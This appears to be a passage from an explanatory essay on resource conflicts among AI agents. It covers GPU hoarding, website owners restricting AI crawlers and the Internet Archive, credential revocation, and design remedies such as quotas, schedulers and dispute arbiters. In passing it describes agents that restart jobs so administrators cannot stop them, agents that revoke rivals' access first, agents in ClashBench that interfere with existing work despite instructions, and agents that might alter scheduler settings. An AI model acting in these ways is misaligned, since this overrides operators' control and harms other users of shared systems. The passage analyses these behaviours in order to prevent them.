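Compute is rivalrous, and the simplest way for an agent to defend it is to keep hold of it. Suppose two agents each need the same GPU for three separate hours, with an hour of other work after each of the first two. If they alternate, both finish within six hours. But an agent that releases the GPU can't be sure of getting it back, so the first one may keep it during its two idle hours. The second agent then can't start until the sixth hour and finishes after ten. The first agent's precaution delays the second by four hours, even though the first has taken nothing from anyone.

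Automatic restarts can do similar damage. If a job restarts whenever somebody stops it, a rival can't keep it stopped, but neither can an administrator who needs the machine for something more urgent.

### Website owners and AI crawlers

Others can copy data, so its holder has to keep it secret or control who can read it. Website owners have faced this problem on a large scale because AI companies use crawlers, programs that download pages automatically, to collect training text. These owners are people and companies, not software agents, but researchers have measured how they respond.

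Like the makers in the laboratory experiment on copying, a website owner can lose income without losing the original. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system that would let sites give consent and charge for access, cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 people in the United States in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits with an AI-generated summary and 15 percent of visits without one. These figures are approximate because Pew repeated the searches later to find out which ones produced a summary. Summaries may also appear more often for questions that need no further reading. Crawlers also use some of a site's server capacity, which, unlike the text, is rivalrous.

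Many site owners state their wishes in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. The file cannot keep a crawler out, and some crawlers get around it by disguising their identity. Still, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one earlier study that found moderate compliance among AI crawlers and another that found that the major ones generally respect the file. This compliance may reflect deterrence as well as respect for a norm, since a company that ignored the file would risk lawsuits and bad publicity.

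These restrictions spread quickly. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes a "rapid decline of the AI data commons". According to *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in the training collections studied in April 2023, but more than 5 percent by April 2024. For the most actively maintained sites, they came to cover more than a quarter of the text.

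The share of sites that disallow a particular crawler can be much smaller. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.0 percent of websites disallowed the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity, while 4.0 percent disallowed Google's ordinary search crawler. Several newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but not those of its competitors because they had licensing agreements with OpenAI. Sites can therefore restrict access to get paid as well as to keep others out.

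Crawlers that do not belong to AI companies also lose access. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) found that, among the crawlers sites restricted most often, the majority either collect text for training or build web archives that AI developers can use. In its sample, 71 domains had turned away all crawlers.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit, preserves old web pages and offers them free through its Wayback Machine. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) reported that more than 340 local news sites in the United States had restricted the Archive. Publishers worry that AI companies will collect their articles from the Archive instead, which would be a form of displacement. The New York Times gave this reason for blocking the Archive, according to SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine*.

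It is unclear how well founded the worry is. No publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken its articles this way, although The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger* quotes Forbes as saying there is evidence that models trained on the Archive. Fewer publishers made this decision than the number of sites suggests, because SAN reports that USA Today Co. owns 80 percent of the sites.

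When news sites block the Internet Archive to stop AI scraping, they also harm people who have taken nothing. The editor of a newsletter in New York State said in a petition that he relies on archived articles from local newspapers that have closed. A journalism librarian warned of a lasting loss of primary sources. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) adds that researchers have to turn to commercial archives, which publishers generally still allow to index their articles. None of these accounts measures the harm. An agent that closed a shared dataset to keep out one rival would similarly harm agents that only wanted to read it.

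### Tools that somebody can switch off

A credential is a password or digital key that gives its holder access to a tool. An agent can copy a credential as easily as a file, but the issuer can revoke it, which stops every copy from working. However carefully an agent guards its credential, it can therefore use the tool only as long as the issuer allows.

The power to revoke other agents' credentials is both a strong defence and a strong weapon. If A and B are both administrators of a server, A can cancel B's access, and B then can't cancel A's. Whoever acts first wins, so each has a reason to strike early, as Hobbes described, even if both would prefer to share the server.

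The system's owner can remove this incentive by letting agents use a tool without letting them manage each other's access. Keys that expire after, say, an hour also limit how long a thief can use them, so an agent has less reason to lock out everyone who might have copied one.

### Design in place of private defence

A quota gives each agent a fixed share of a resource, which prevents one agent from taking everything but can be wasteful. If five agents each have a fifth of a machine and only two have work to do, three fifths of it stand idle. A scheduler, a program that decides which job runs when, can lend out the idle shares and return them on demand. In the GPU example, it could give the second agent the first one's idle hours and guarantee that the first gets the GPU back on time, so the first would have no reason to hold on to it when it isn't using it.

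A scheduler controls how many resources a job receives, but somebody still has to check how the job uses them. *Let It Flow* describes a system ROME's developers already had for deciding which jobs to admit and how to divide resources among them.

Visible ownership records could help an agent decide whether to stop an unfamiliar program. Each job's record would list its owner, purpose, expected finishing time and contact details. But records alone may change little, since many agents in ClashBench interfered even when told not to affect existing work. *terms.txt* makes a similar criticism of robots.txt, which it describes as a signal of preference being used as a licensing system.

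Agents also need somewhere to take a dispute. Anthropic notes that they have "no court to appeal to" and no reputation to lose. It suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on protocols, but says whether this works would depend on their instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. A person or program with the authority to pause both agents' jobs would be a firmer solution.

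A person may take hours to answer, so the system also needs a rule for who holds the resource in the meantime. It would have to record who held the resource before the dispute began and return it to that agent. If it instead left the resource with the current holder, as in the bourgeois strategy, agents who knew this would have a reason to grab the resource just before they complained.

All these measures except the voluntary forum depend on central enforcement. A quota restrains agents only if they can't change it, and a ruling ends a dispute only if somebody can carry it out. Agents' restraint under such controls is therefore not evidence that they follow a norm.

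The controls also have to cover every important way of taking resources. Tierra's operating system rationed processor time and prevented programs from writing in each other's memory, but it let them read and run each other's code, which is how the parasites reproduced. If a machine strictly limits processor time, agents might compete over whatever the limits don't cover, such as places in the queue or the right to change the scheduler's settings.
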